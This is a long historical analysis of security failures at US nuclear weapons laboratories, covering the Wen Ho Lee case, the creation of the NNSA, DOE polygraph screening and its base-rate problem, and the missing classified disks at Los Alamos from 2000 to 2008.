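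Lee had been told of the suspension at about five that afternoon. He tried to get back into the secure area four times at 9:36 p.m., and again at 3:31 a.m. By 10 February he had tried almost 20 times and had sometimes succeeded. He later told investigators that the tapes had been in his office on the day of the polygraph and that he had destroyed them.

Nobody was watching Lee because nearly everyone thought he had passed the polygraph. The FBI's Albuquerque office wrote in January that he did not appear to be the source of the W88 leak. On 2 February DOE signed a memorandum letting him return to his old job. The same day, the FBI's polygraph specialists, who had finally examined the charts, reported that he had not passed. No later reviewer would support a reading more favorable than "inconclusive".

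On 10 February the FBI gave Lee its own polygraph test and concluded that he had failed. He had already been deleting files from the open system, and he deleted more within two hours of learning the result. He had also called the computer help desk to ask why deleted files weren't disappearing immediately. An FBI agent later testified that the bureau came within days of losing the evidence.

Agents questioned Lee again in early March, when *The New York Times* was about to publish a story on the suspected theft. On 7 March one of them reminded him that the government had electrocuted the Rosenbergs, a remark Freeh later called inappropriate. Los Alamos fired Lee on 8 March for failing to report contacts with people from a sensitive country, mishandling classified viewgraphs, keeping a password in an unsuitable place and apparently trying to deceive management. The laboratory didn't know about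 the tapes when it fired him.

Two weeks later investigators searching his office found a printed list of the files he had put on the open system.

### Fifty-nine counts and one guilty plea

In June 1999 the US attorney for New Mexico, John Kelly, told Lee's lawyers that he would not bring the most serious espionage charge, which covers passing secrets to a foreign power. A grand jury instead indicted Lee on 10 December 1999 on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. Prosecutors relied heavily on a provision of the Atomic Energy Act never before used in a prosecution. They had to prove that Lee intended to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and they relied on circumstantial evidence, including his secrecy, his lies and the lack of any work-related reason to move the files.

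At the bail hearings, Stephen Younger, who ran the Los Alamos weapons program, testified that the codes could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Judge James Parker refused bail on 30 December, mainly because seven of the ten tapes were missing, but urged the government to relax the conditions of Lee's confinement.

Lee was 59 when he went to jail. Guards kept him alone in a cell and put him in leg irons and handcuffs whenever he left it. His family could visit for one hour a week with an FBI agent present, and at first they had to speak English. The Senate Judiciary Committee found that the special restrictions lacked proper legal authority until Reno signed an order in mid-January. It also questioned why, if Lee's communications were so dangerous, the government had not sought a wiretap in the nine months between his dismissal and his arrest.

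The government's case weakened in August 2000, when the lead FBI agent withdrew testimony that Lee had misled a colleague about why he wanted to use the tape drive. On 24 August Parker agreed to release Lee, but an appeals court put the order on hold. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information and promised to explain what had happened to the tapes. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served.

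Parker apologized to Lee from the bench. "I believe you were terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial", he said, adding that the executive branch had led him astray. He did not say that Lee was innocent. Freeh defended the agreement as the best way to find out where the data had gone. But Lee's lawyer had offered a polygraph on that question on the morning of the arrest, so the Senate committee concluded that prosecutors could have had nearly the same deal nine months earlier.

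Lee had also sued the government for leaking information about him to reporters in violation of the Privacy Act. He settled in June 2006 for about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000 for legal fees and taxes, without admitting that it had broken the law. Five news organizations, which were not defendants, contributed $750,000 because their reporters faced contempt penalties for refusing to name their sources.

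### The charge of ethnic profiling

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said publicly in 1999 that investigators had singled out Lee largely because he was Chinese American. The accusation spread widely and discouraged some Asian American scientists from working at the laboratories.

A June 1995 document seemed to support him. In it, a DOE official planning the inquiry proposed, as an "initial consideration", identifying US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. The official called this a logical starting point because American intelligence agencies believed that China mainly recruited ethnic Chinese.

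Bellows's team found no racial bias. According to *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, nobody carried out the proposal, and investigators built their lists from access to W88 data, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors. Of the 20 Livermore employees named in the report, nine had been born in the United States and eight in mainland China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Lee's name came up repeatedly because of the 1982 call and the FBI's open inquiry. One man, whose name the government deleted, told the team that he himself had probably drawn attention to Lee. The team called this ironic, which suggests that he was one of the people alleging bias.

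The Senate committee also rejected the charge. Both reviews make a good case that it was reasonable to investigate Lee, but they are less convincing on whether ethnicity affected how investigators read the evidence against him. The draft surveillance application cited China's practice of recruiting ethnic Chinese as part of the case and treated the Lees' vacations in China as a possible sign of recruitment. Under that reasoning, a white physicist with the same travel record would have looked less suspicious. China's recruiting habits may justify warning employees who are likely targets, but they are very weak evidence that a particular employee accepted an approach.

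Lee's lawyers argued in court that the government had prosecuted him selectively, and Judge Parker ordered the government to give the court a large volume of documents to review privately. The plea agreement came shortly before the deadline for handing them over, so no judge ever ruled on the claim.

### Espionage, rule-breaking and the conduct of the inquiry

The evidence that Lee gave China the W88 data is weak. In late 1998 FBI agents learned that about 250 people had access to the information each year, and a senior agent in Albuquerque later thought there could easily be 300 suspects. In September 1999 the FBI reopened the W88 investigation to cover more people and places, and Lee was apparently no longer a suspect.

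The allegation that Lee helped China with codes is harder to dismiss, because he copied codes. In August 1998 an FBI agent posing as a Chinese official telephoned him and suggested meeting at a hotel. Lee agreed, then called back ten minutes later to decline, citing the laboratory's reporting rules. He accepted a pager number the next day and failed to mention it when DOE's security staff questioned him. That omission was poor behaviour for someone with a Q clearance, but declining the meeting would be strange behaviour for a spy working for China.

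No one has shown that the tapes reached a foreign government. Investigators found letters in which Lee sought jobs overseas, so he may have wanted the codes for his career. He later said he had made the copies as backups. His deletions and his attempts to enter X Division at night show that he knew he had something to hide, but not whether it was espionage or a serious security violation.

There is little doubt about the violation, since Lee admitted one felony and his lawyers could not credibly dispute that he made the tapes. People still disagreed about how dangerous the tapes were. A technical expert told the FBI in April 1999 that the files would not be enough for a foreign power to build or duplicate American weapons but would save it years of research. This claim was grave, but much more modest than Younger's.

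The reviewers agreed that the government had handled the investigation badly but divided the blame differently. Bellows's team blamed DOE for misleading the FBI and the FBI for accepting DOE's claims without testing them. For a long time, the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence program. The Senate Judiciary Committee was less critical of DOE's report, which included a warning that other suspects were possible, and more critical of the FBI, which could have treated the report as a starting point. Bellows is more convincing about the report, because DOE had removed the plan that would have shown the FBI where else to look. But the senators are right that the FBI didn't need DOE's theory to examine Lee's computer, since it had heard about the codes in 1994.

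Congress addressed some of these failures in the Counterintelligence Reform Act of December 2000. The Act requires the attorney general to explain in writing why a surveillance request falls short when the FBI director asks for it in writing. It also requires the director to notify the affected agency in writing when the FBI opens a full espionage investigation, and to assess how the agency's own actions might affect the case.

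## The creation of the NNSA and the polygraph program, 1998–2006

The reforms that followed the China allegations began before Wen Ho Lee was widely known outside the government. In July 1997 DOE officials briefed Samuel Berger, President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, on suspected Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories. Berger asked the National Counterintelligence Policy Board, an interagency committee, to review how DOE protected itself against foreign spies. The board reported in September that reviewers had documented serious problems for at least ten years and that DOE had acted on few of their recommendations.

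### The 1998 directive

According to a later account by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, several senior officials doubted that an energy secretary could force the changes through alone. They feared that DOE's staff would ignore the secretary, but thought the staff "might at least listen" to the president. The White House therefore drafted a presidential order, which Clinton signed as Presidential Decision Directive 61 on 11 February 1998.

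The order was classified, but an unclassified summary, the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, sets out its provisions. Counterintelligence became a separate office that reported directly to the energy secretary, and a senior FBI official had to run it. The office replaced DOE's field offices in overseeing laboratory counterintelligence. Each laboratory's counterintelligence officers would report to it and have direct access to their laboratory director.

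The directive also required DOE to write counterintelligence goals and performance measures into its laboratory contracts. The laboratories had been free to ignore DOE's earlier advice, but a contractor that ignored the new office would now be failing to meet its contract.

Edward Curran, the FBI official who took the job in April 1998, finished his plan by 1 July, the day after Energy Secretary Federico Peña resigned. Bill Richardson replaced Peña in August, and the laboratories did not receive the final plan until March 1999, more than a year after Clinton signed the directive. In the meantime, DOE officials argued about whether the program should cover every laboratory or only the weapons laboratories. They accepted polygraph testing only after Berger and the director of the CIA intervened.

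DOE's counterintelligence budget had grown from $2 million to $31 million since 1995, according to Clinton (1999) in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Status of the U.S. Department of Energy's Counterintelligence Implementation* (1999) counted 46 actions in the final plan. By June 1999 DOE reported that it had substantially met the directive's requirements, and it had assigned experienced counterintelligence officers to the weapons laboratories.

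### The Cox and Rudman reports

The House committee under Christopher Cox made its findings public on 25 May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads. A month earlier, the intelligence agencies had made the more cautious claim that China had obtained nuclear weapons information through espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its weapons program.

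In March 1999 Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the laboratories. Its chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, led a four-member panel that interviewed more than 100 people in about three months. The panel endorsed the intelligence agencies' assessment and rejected two more extreme views, that China had learned very little and that it had nearly duplicated the W88. It also noted that key W88 information had been available to many government and military organizations since at least 1983, so the leak could have come from outside the laboratories.

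According to CRS, reporters learned in October 2000 that the FBI had shifted its investigation towards the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that China had taken more missile secrets than nuclear ones. Congress had already reorganized the weapons program by then. The reorganization therefore rested on the laboratories' long, well-documented record of poor security and on a theory about the W88 that was not well documented.

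The Rudman report called DOE "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself". Its main evidence was that officials had repeatedly defeated reforms by waiting for the reformers to leave. DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years. In late 1996, Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis ordered new security and counterintelligence measures, and staff dropped most of them when he left.

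The panel also thought that so many people supervised the laboratories that no one was responsible. Sandia answered to a local DOE office of about 55 people, which answered to a field office of about 1,300 in Albuquerque. Several headquarters offices in Washington also monitored Sandia's contract. By comparison, the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates American spy satellites, managed more than 1,000 contracts with about 250 contract officers, though the panel acknowledged that building satellites and designing warheads were different jobs.

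The panel reported that one laboratory, told to monitor outgoing email for secrets, checked the messages but not the attachments. Richardson had shut down the weapons laboratories' classified computers for weeks that spring to improve security, but when the panel finished its report in June, an employee could still copy weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it, as Lee had done.

The panel's argument for its remedy was less convincing. It cited NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as evidence that separately run organizations could combine good science with respectable security. But NASA does mostly open research, so its record is weak evidence about how to run a laboratory that holds weapon designs.

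### A semi-autonomous agency

Rudman's panel proposed that Congress create either an independent agency whose head reported to the president or a semi-autonomous one inside DOE. The semi-autonomous agency would be "strictly segregated from the rest of the department". Its head would report only to the energy secretary and have separate lawyers, personnel staff, budget, security chief and counterintelligence chief. The panel thought either arrangement could work but firmly opposed giving the laboratories to the Defense Department.

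Richardson did not want to lose control of the weapons program. *Nuclear Security Panel Assails Energy Dept* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that he "heatedly defended" his department. A day after releasing the report, Rudman responded that Richardson was "being seduced by his own bureaucracy" (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Four Senate committees then held a joint hearing with both men. According to the American Institute of Physics, more than a third of the Senate took part, and some speakers warned against harming basic science at the laboratories.

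Congress chose to make the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a semi-autonomous agency within DOE. It passed the NNSA Act in September 1999 as part of the annual defense bill, and the agency began work on 1 March 2000. Its administrator, who is also an under secretary of energy, runs the weapons laboratories and production plants. The secretary can direct NNSA's staff and contractors only through the administrator, and no other DOE official can give them orders. For example, DOE's security chief could still help write a department-wide policy on classified disks, but could no longer order Los Alamos to follow it. The Act also gave NNSA its own security and counterintelligence offices.

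Critics feared that the secretary would remain responsible for the weapons program while losing the staff needed to control it. Clinton signed the bill but objected to this restriction, and he told Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself. The first separate administrator, General John Gordon, took office in mid-2000.

The split caused trouble in counterintelligence first. DOE and NNSA now had separate offices looking for the same foreign spies, sometimes at neighboring sites. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported continuing doubts about whether this could work, and DOE repeatedly complained that it did not. In 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy*, Congress let the department merge the two offices under its own control, temporarily at first. By then DOE had also put intelligence and counterintelligence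 back into one office, undoing the separation Clinton ordered in 1998.

In 2014, a panel created by Congress concluded that the NNSA reform had failed to produce the effective organization that Congress wanted. The panel was led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. DOE and NNSA had overlapping headquarters staffs, and the boundary between them made responsibility less clear. The panel recommended returning the weapons program to the secretary's direct control, but Congress kept NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency.

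The Augustine-Mies panel judged management as a whole, including construction projects and relations with the military, so its verdict is only partly about security. Still, there is little evidence that the new structure made secrets safer. Los Alamos lost track of classified disks and drives several times in NNSA's first years, and the clearest improvements, more money and better counterintelligence staff, came before NNSA existed. Security might have been worse without the reorganization, but nobody has a good way to test that.

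### Who took the polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during a series of yes-or-no questions. An examiner compares the reactions to different questions and treats stronger reactions to the important ones as a sign of lying. DOE had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents, and in March 1999 it began using them for screening, which means testing employees when there is no incident to investigate.

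The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* traces the growth in the number of people subject to testing. The first program applied to about 800 people in especially sensitive work. In August 1999 DOE proposed covering about 3,000, including contractor employees. Congress then ordered testing for whole categories of workers, which raised the number to about 13,000. Richardson said in December that testing 800 would be enough, but the next year Congress added everyone with access to sensitive compartmented information, a tightly controlled class of intelligence material. The potential total eventually passed 20,000.

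The examiners asked about six subjects:

- espionage;
- sabotage;
- terrorism;
- unauthorized disclosure of classified information;
- unauthorized contact with foreigners;
- deliberate damage to, or malicious misuse of, government information or defense systems.

The test was narrower than the ones some intelligence agencies give, because it left out private matters such as drug use.

The Department of Energy explained in its *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) that it hoped testing would deter leaks, reveal them early enough to limit the damage, and help it grant interim clearances quickly. The department had received 105 written comments and heard 87 speakers, many of whom argued that the polygraph did not work. It replied that Congress had made testing compulsory during the comment period, so it could no longer drop the idea. It also noted that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security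 Agency tested applicants and still recruited good scientists.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In November 2000 DOE commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on polygraphs. The academy's research arm, the National Research Council, published the review as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review committee found 57 studies good enough to use, all of which tested people about specific incidents, mostly staged crimes. In those studies the polygraph separated liars from truthful people "well above chance, though well below perfection".

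The committee expected screening to be less accurate than testing about a specific incident, partly because the questions are vaguer. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but a physicist asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person may remember a conversation at a conference and not know whether it counts.

A more serious problem would remain even if the test worked well. The committee considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, and assumed the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than the research supported. At that index, a liar would get a more suspicious score than a truthful person nine times out of ten.

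An examiner has to choose how suspicious a score must be for someone to fail. The committee calculated the results for a low threshold, meant to catch 80 percent of the spies, and a high one, meant to avoid accusing loyal people.

| Setting | People flagged | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

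At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags about 16 percent of loyal employees. In a group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies, about 1,606 people would fail, and only eight of them, or about one in 200, would be spies. Investigators would have to examine all 1,606 to find those eight.

The strict setting reduces the false alarms to 39, and about one in 20 of those who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. About one in 1,250 of the employees who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 of all employees tested, so passing is almost no evidence of loyalty.

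Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is the share of people tested who have the trait a test is meant to detect, and when it is very low, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose instead that ten people had access to a missing document and one of them stole it. At the same sensitive setting, the polygraph would flag the thief 80 percent of the time and each innocent person 16 percent of the time. Over many such cases, more than a third of the people flagged would be guilty, compared with one in 200 in the screening example.

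The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, disagreed with the committee about the test's accuracy. It cited 80 research projects that found the test 80 to 98 percent accurate, and argued that screening relies on the same bodily reactions as other polygraph tests. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test that was right 98 percent of the time about both groups would flag about 10 spies and 200 loyal people, which investigators could handle. At 80 percent, it would flag 8 spies and about 2,000 loyal people. But most of the association's studies also concerned specific incidents, so they are weak evidence that screening reaches 98 percent accuracy.

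The committee also worried that a trained spy might learn to control the reactions that the polygraph measures, although the committee had no access to any classified research on this. It was also concerned by evidence that truthful people who belonged to stigmatized groups, or whom others believed guilty, could react as liars are expected to. After the Lee case, Chinese American scientists had reason to share this concern.

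The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, and that if agencies used it anyway, a bad result should lead only to further investigation.

### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of screening reasonably reply that the test can be useful without being accurate. An employee who expects a polygraph may decide against selling a secret, and a person with something to hide may not apply. Others confess during the interview. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1983 that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted than about the polygraph charts. In 2000 the Redmond Panel, a group of experts that reviewed DOE counterintelligence for the House intelligence committee, called the polygraph an "essential element" of the program.

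The National Research Council accepted much of this. It thought screening probably deterred some violations and produced some admissions, but only because people believed in the test. That is a problem at a weapons laboratory, where many of the staff can follow the base-rate calculation and, as the Redmond Panel found, already doubted the polygraph. Admissions are also most likely to come from people with minor lapses to confess, since a professional spy has much stronger reasons to stay quiet.

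Polygraphs can also create false confidence, which nearly led to Lee's return to weapons work after his first DOE polygraph. Deterrence therefore justifies the testing only if managers privately trust it less than their employees do, which is difficult to achieve when both groups read the same reports.

### The narrower rule

Congress had ordered DOE to write a new polygraph rule that took the review into account. In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing program, citing the wars in Iraq and against terrorism. Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate energy committee, criticized him. That September Abraham's deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, said he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to routine testing from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

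The Department of Energy (2005) published a revised proposal in January, explaining that the 1999 law requiring mass testing would lapse once the new rule was fully in force. The final version, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further and ended routine polygraph screening. Nine of the ten sources that sent comments opposed mandatory screening, but DOE refused to abandon the polygraph altogether because Congress had told it to write new polygraph rules. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007.

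That rule, part 709 of title 10, was still in force in August 2026, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations. It requires a counterintelligence evaluation before a person gets certain kinds of access and at least every five years afterwards. The evaluation starts with a review of the person's security file and need not include a polygraph. The rule covers intelligence and counterintelligence staff, people with access to sensitive compartmented information or certain special access programs, and anyone who sees Top Secret information more than twice a quarter. The energy secretary can approve adding other positions, including some in NNSA and the Human Reliability Program.

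DOE may require a polygraph as part of that evaluation if it finds signs of hidden ties to a foreign power or terrorists, or if another agency demands the test before sharing its work. It may also test people at random from a pool that includes everyone subject to the five-year evaluation, people who regularly use information on how to defeat a weapon's safeguards, and administrators of classified computer systems. The National Research Council had noted that random tests probably deter people better than scheduled ones.

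The base-rate problem is much smaller when DOE tests people because of a specific warning sign, such as hidden foreign contacts, since they are more likely to be spies than employees in general. Random testing does not reduce the problem, so it makes sense only as a deterrent.

DOE can also order a test after a specific incident with a possible foreign connection. For NNSA staff, the NNSA administrator makes that decision after hearing from DOE's counterintelligence director. Employees with classified access may also ask for a test in these cases. Someone who refuses an ordered test normally loses access to the protected information, and DOE reviews the person's clearance. However, the 2006 rule kept DOE's ban on firing people or cutting off their access because of a polygraph result alone.

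## Missing disks and drives at Los Alamos, 2000–2008

Between 2000 and 2006, Los Alamos repeatedly failed to account for portable drives and disks that held, or were supposed to hold, the kind of data Wen Ho Lee had copied to tape. Cases in 2000, 2004 and 2006 became national scandals, but only the 2006 case ended with proof that secrets had left the laboratory.

### The drives behind the copying machine

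The Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) is a group of weapons specialists who volunteer to find and disable a terrorist's nuclear device. In 2000 it kept three identical emergency kits at Los Alamos, in a vault in X Division, where Lee had worked. One kit included two laptop hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards. The Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* reported that they held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons. Officials said the drives would work in almost any laptop without a password.

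Late on 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, two team members went to the vault to rescue the equipment and found the drives missing. DOE's rules required them to report the loss within eight hours, but the laboratory's director, John Browne, did not learn of it until 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier inside X Division's security perimeter, in an area that searchers had already checked.

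Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, to review the case. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, could not say whether someone had stolen the drives or misplaced them, or where they had been. They avoided interviewing the people under suspicion because the FBI was investigating whether X Division scientists had covered up the loss. DOE's security chief, Eugene Habiger, thought human error more likely than espionage. Browne conceded that any of the 26 people with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them.

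Nobody established when the drives left the vault either. Officials said the last full inventory of the team's equipment was in January, and the Los Angeles Times reported that someone had seen the drives during an inventory on 7 April. But the FBI thought they had probably disappeared in March, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). If the FBI was right, the reported April sighting was a mistake.

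Some employees told Baker and Hamilton that the late report had broken no rule because the drives were not "missing" until 30 May, when staff confirmed that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Laboratory managers rejected this argument, and the rules did require staff to report a potential loss immediately. But staff had no reliable record of who had taken a drive, so they needed three weeks to determine whether the drives had been borrowed or lost.

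Baker and Hamilton also found that no one was clearly responsible for the team's security. Los Alamos managers thought DOE was responsible, while some DOE officials thought Los Alamos was. The University of California's contract made the university responsible, but a former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories said he had not known this.

On 19 June, Richardson ordered stricter vault logs and the encryption of some media. Baker and Hamilton recommended bar codes, sign-out procedures and an end to sharing the vault with another program. They also warned that employees who feared prosecution for mistakes would start to hide them.

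The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later claimed in *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* that the laboratory had lost another drive after introducing bar codes and sign-out sheets. The claim rests on unnamed sources.

### The disks that never existed

In December 2003 the laboratory could not account for ten classified disks, and in May 2004 it lost track of another item scheduled for destruction. Officials said that neither case threatened national security. But when staff reported two more disks missing on 7 July, the laboratory called the loss "very serious."

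A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The director, Peter Nanos, who had seen safety figures worsen for two years, stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said the investigation showed "widespread disregard of security procedures", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lapse Halts Work at Los Alamos*.

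GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk as work resumed. Most were office work and other low-risk tasks, all of which had permission to restart by 18 August. The 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, needed much more review. Restarting any work with classified disks also required the deputy energy secretary's approval. The laboratory reopened the last of its disk libraries in January 2005, and the shutdown officially ended on 27 May.

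By mid-August 2004 newspapers were reporting that the disks had never existed, and DOE confirmed this in January 2005. Someone had entered bar codes in the inventory for two disks that were never made. The FBI separately reached the same conclusion.

According to GAO, the responsible employees later falsified inventory records to cover up the mistake. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that Nanos told a House hearing that someone had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory fired two people over the sheet and said that an honest inventory might have solved the mystery quickly. The falsification fits Baker and Hamilton's warning about fear but doesn't confirm it, since people also falsify routine paperwork because they are lazy or busy.

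The false inventory sheet was arguably worse than an ordinary loss. If employees would sign for two disks that did not exist, their signatures were poor evidence that the other disks were in the safe.

### What the shutdown cost

Los Alamos put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown.

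The two estimates differ mainly in how they treat a partly reopened unit. Suppose a unit spends $10,000 a day on labor, and low-risk work makes up 40 percent of its time. Once the low-risk work restarted, Los Alamos would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown. NNSA would count the full $10,000 until every activity had restarted. NNSA also included $154 million in overhead that supported the idle programs. GAO calculated that the laboratory's figure would have been about $155 million if it had included these support costs.

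Neither estimate included the cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent safety and security problems that reviewers found during the shutdown. Several weapons programs, including the W76 warhead refurbishment, missed interim deadlines, though nearly all had caught up by the end of September 2005.

Nanos was also responding to the laser injury and a long series of other accidents, so neither cost figure can be attributed solely to the two nonexistent disks. Reviewers found 430 problems that staff had to fix before work could restart. But a halt limited to hazardous work and classified media would have addressed most of these concerns without stopping everyone else's work. Many of the laboratory's scientists bitterly resented the shutdown.

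The government paid nearly all of the cost of the shutdown. NNSA's local manager accepted most of the costs as reasonable but moved to disallow $14.3 million, which the university was still contesting in late 2005. DOE also cut the university's management fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, which CBS News described as the largest such reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*, the committee's chairman, Joe Barton, supported the shutdown but objected to taxpayers paying for it.

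### A new contractor

The University of California had never had to compete for the Los Alamos contract. In April 2003, after a separate scandal over purchasing and missing property, Abraham announced that DOE would open the contract to other bidders. The 2004 shutdown came later and damaged the university's case for keeping the laboratory. In February 2005, after DOE had confirmed that the disks never existed, the university's regents still had not decided whether to bid.

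In December 2005 DOE awarded the contract to run the laboratory to Los Alamos National Security, a company formed by the University of California, Bechtel and two other engineering firms. The company took over on 1 June 2006. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) lists the competition for the contract among the government's responses to the laboratory's repeated security problems.

The new contract allowed the government to withhold more money. NNSA invited bids with a maximum annual fee between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, at least six times what the university could have earned in 2004, and tied 70 percent of the fee to performance. The contractor could also earn extensions, up to a total term of 20 years. GAO objected that a performance score of 85 percent would be enough to qualify for an extension, whereas Sandia's contractor needed 90 percent, the level that DOE called "outstanding".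 NNSA replied that the contractor would also have to meet other criteria.

GAO's objection was reasonable, but it is hard to say how much a fee can change. Mostly the same people handled disks before and after June 2006, and they do not receive the fee. The fee can push managers to spend more on security, which helps, but slowly.

### The archivist's thumb drive

The first serious breach under the new contractor came within eight weeks. Jessica Quintana worked for another company at the laboratory, converting classified documents to electronic form. On 27 July 2006 she printed classified pages in a secure area, copied other files to a thumb drive and took everything home in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information*.

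The material stayed in her home for almost 12 weeks. In October, police raided the home in a drug investigation of her roommate and found the drive and about 200 pages of documents. The laboratory might never have learned of the breach without the drug case.

Quintana, then 23, pleaded guilty in May 2007 to a misdemeanor that carried up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Department of Justice described the offence as knowingly removing classified information, and the Associated Press called it negligent handling. Both descriptions fit because she knew what she was taking but apparently had no plan to pass it on. According to Swartz, in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*, she had taken the work home to catch up, and the court gave her two years' probation.

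Even so, the documents were kept for weeks in a house that police had reason to search for drugs, and neither she nor the laboratory could be sure who saw them there.

NNSA penalized both contractors. In July 2007 it proposed a $3 million civil penalty for the university, the largest DOE had ever assessed, and $300,000 for Los Alamos National Security. The university objected that it was no longer the sole manager when Quintana took the files. In September NNSA rejected that argument and imposed the full $3 million. Its *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) blamed weak security controls that the university had set up while it ran the laboratory.

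The division of blame seems fair. A contractor cannot replace every control at a site of about 13,000 workers in eight weeks, and the penalty would have been pointless if the university could escape it by handing over management of the laboratory. Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman also ordered the new contractor to correct the management failures behind the breach.

### Which fix answered which failure

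The laboratory's controls on removable media accumulated over these years, usually in response to the latest scandal.

| Control | How it works | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Bar codes and sign-out records | Each item has a number, and a log shows who has it | In 2000 nobody knew who had the drives or when they had left the vault |
| Central libraries | Security specialists issue the disks and count them | In 2004 employees signed for an inventory they had not taken |
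| Fewer disks and drives | Staff move the data to a classified network and destroy the originals | Staff had tens of thousands of items to track, and lost some |
| Diskless workstations | Files stay on a central server, and the desktop machine has no drive to remove | Users needed classified drives in their offices |
| Disabled ports | The computer will not write to a thumb drive | In 2006 Quintana copied files from a classified system |

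Moving disks into libraries mattered more than bar-coding them. Bar codes identified disks but did not ensure that anyone checked for them, and in 2004 they led to records of two disks that did not exist. Los Alamos moved its disks into 20 central libraries, where library staff, rather than the scientists who used the disks, counted them. The libraries counted daily at first, and in February 2005 NNSA allowed them to count weekly.

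Los Alamos's most measurable success was reducing its stock of classified removable media. The lab had more than 80,000 pieces in late 2003, about 35,000 after a first round of destruction and 20,000 after the shutdown. GAO counted just over 4,300 in 2008.

None of those measures would have stopped Quintana. Her job required access to the files, and the originals stayed where they were, so a count of registered disks would have found none missing. Only a disabled port or a search of her bag would have kept her from taking classified files out on a thumb drive, and a disabled port would not have stopped her from taking the printed pages.

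Diskless workstations keep scientists from misplacing disks, but moving classified work onto a larger network also creates risks. A few computer administrators gain access to much more information, and a badly run network could expose everything on it at once. Lee had exploited that kind of weakness in the 1990s.

### Livermore and Sandia

Neither of the other weapons laboratories had a missing-disk scandal on this scale. Livermore lost a set of master keys in 2003, a serious lapse that involved buildings rather than data.

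After the Los Alamos reports, the deputy energy secretary ordered every DOE site on 23 July 2004 to stop using its most sensitive classified removable media until it had counted them. Almost all the sites resumed work within six weeks, after certifying that they had accounted for everything. Livermore put its cost at about $4.7 million and Sandia at $2.6 million, out of $13.2 million for all the sites outside Los Alamos, but GAO could not verify these figures.

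The result suggests that Los Alamos had worse control of its disks, but the evidence is limited. The sites certified their own counts, and events at Los Alamos that summer had shown that a signed inventory could be very unreliable. Congress and the press also paid more attention to Los Alamos after the Lee case, so a small loss there was more likely to become public.

### Whether the fixes lasted

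In a 2008 audit, GAO credited Los Alamos with consolidating its classified material but doubted that the improvement would last. The laboratory had reported 57 incidents in recent years that compromised or might have compromised classified information, 37 of them in the most serious category. That total depends partly on how willing people were to report incidents, so it can't show whether security was getting better or worse.

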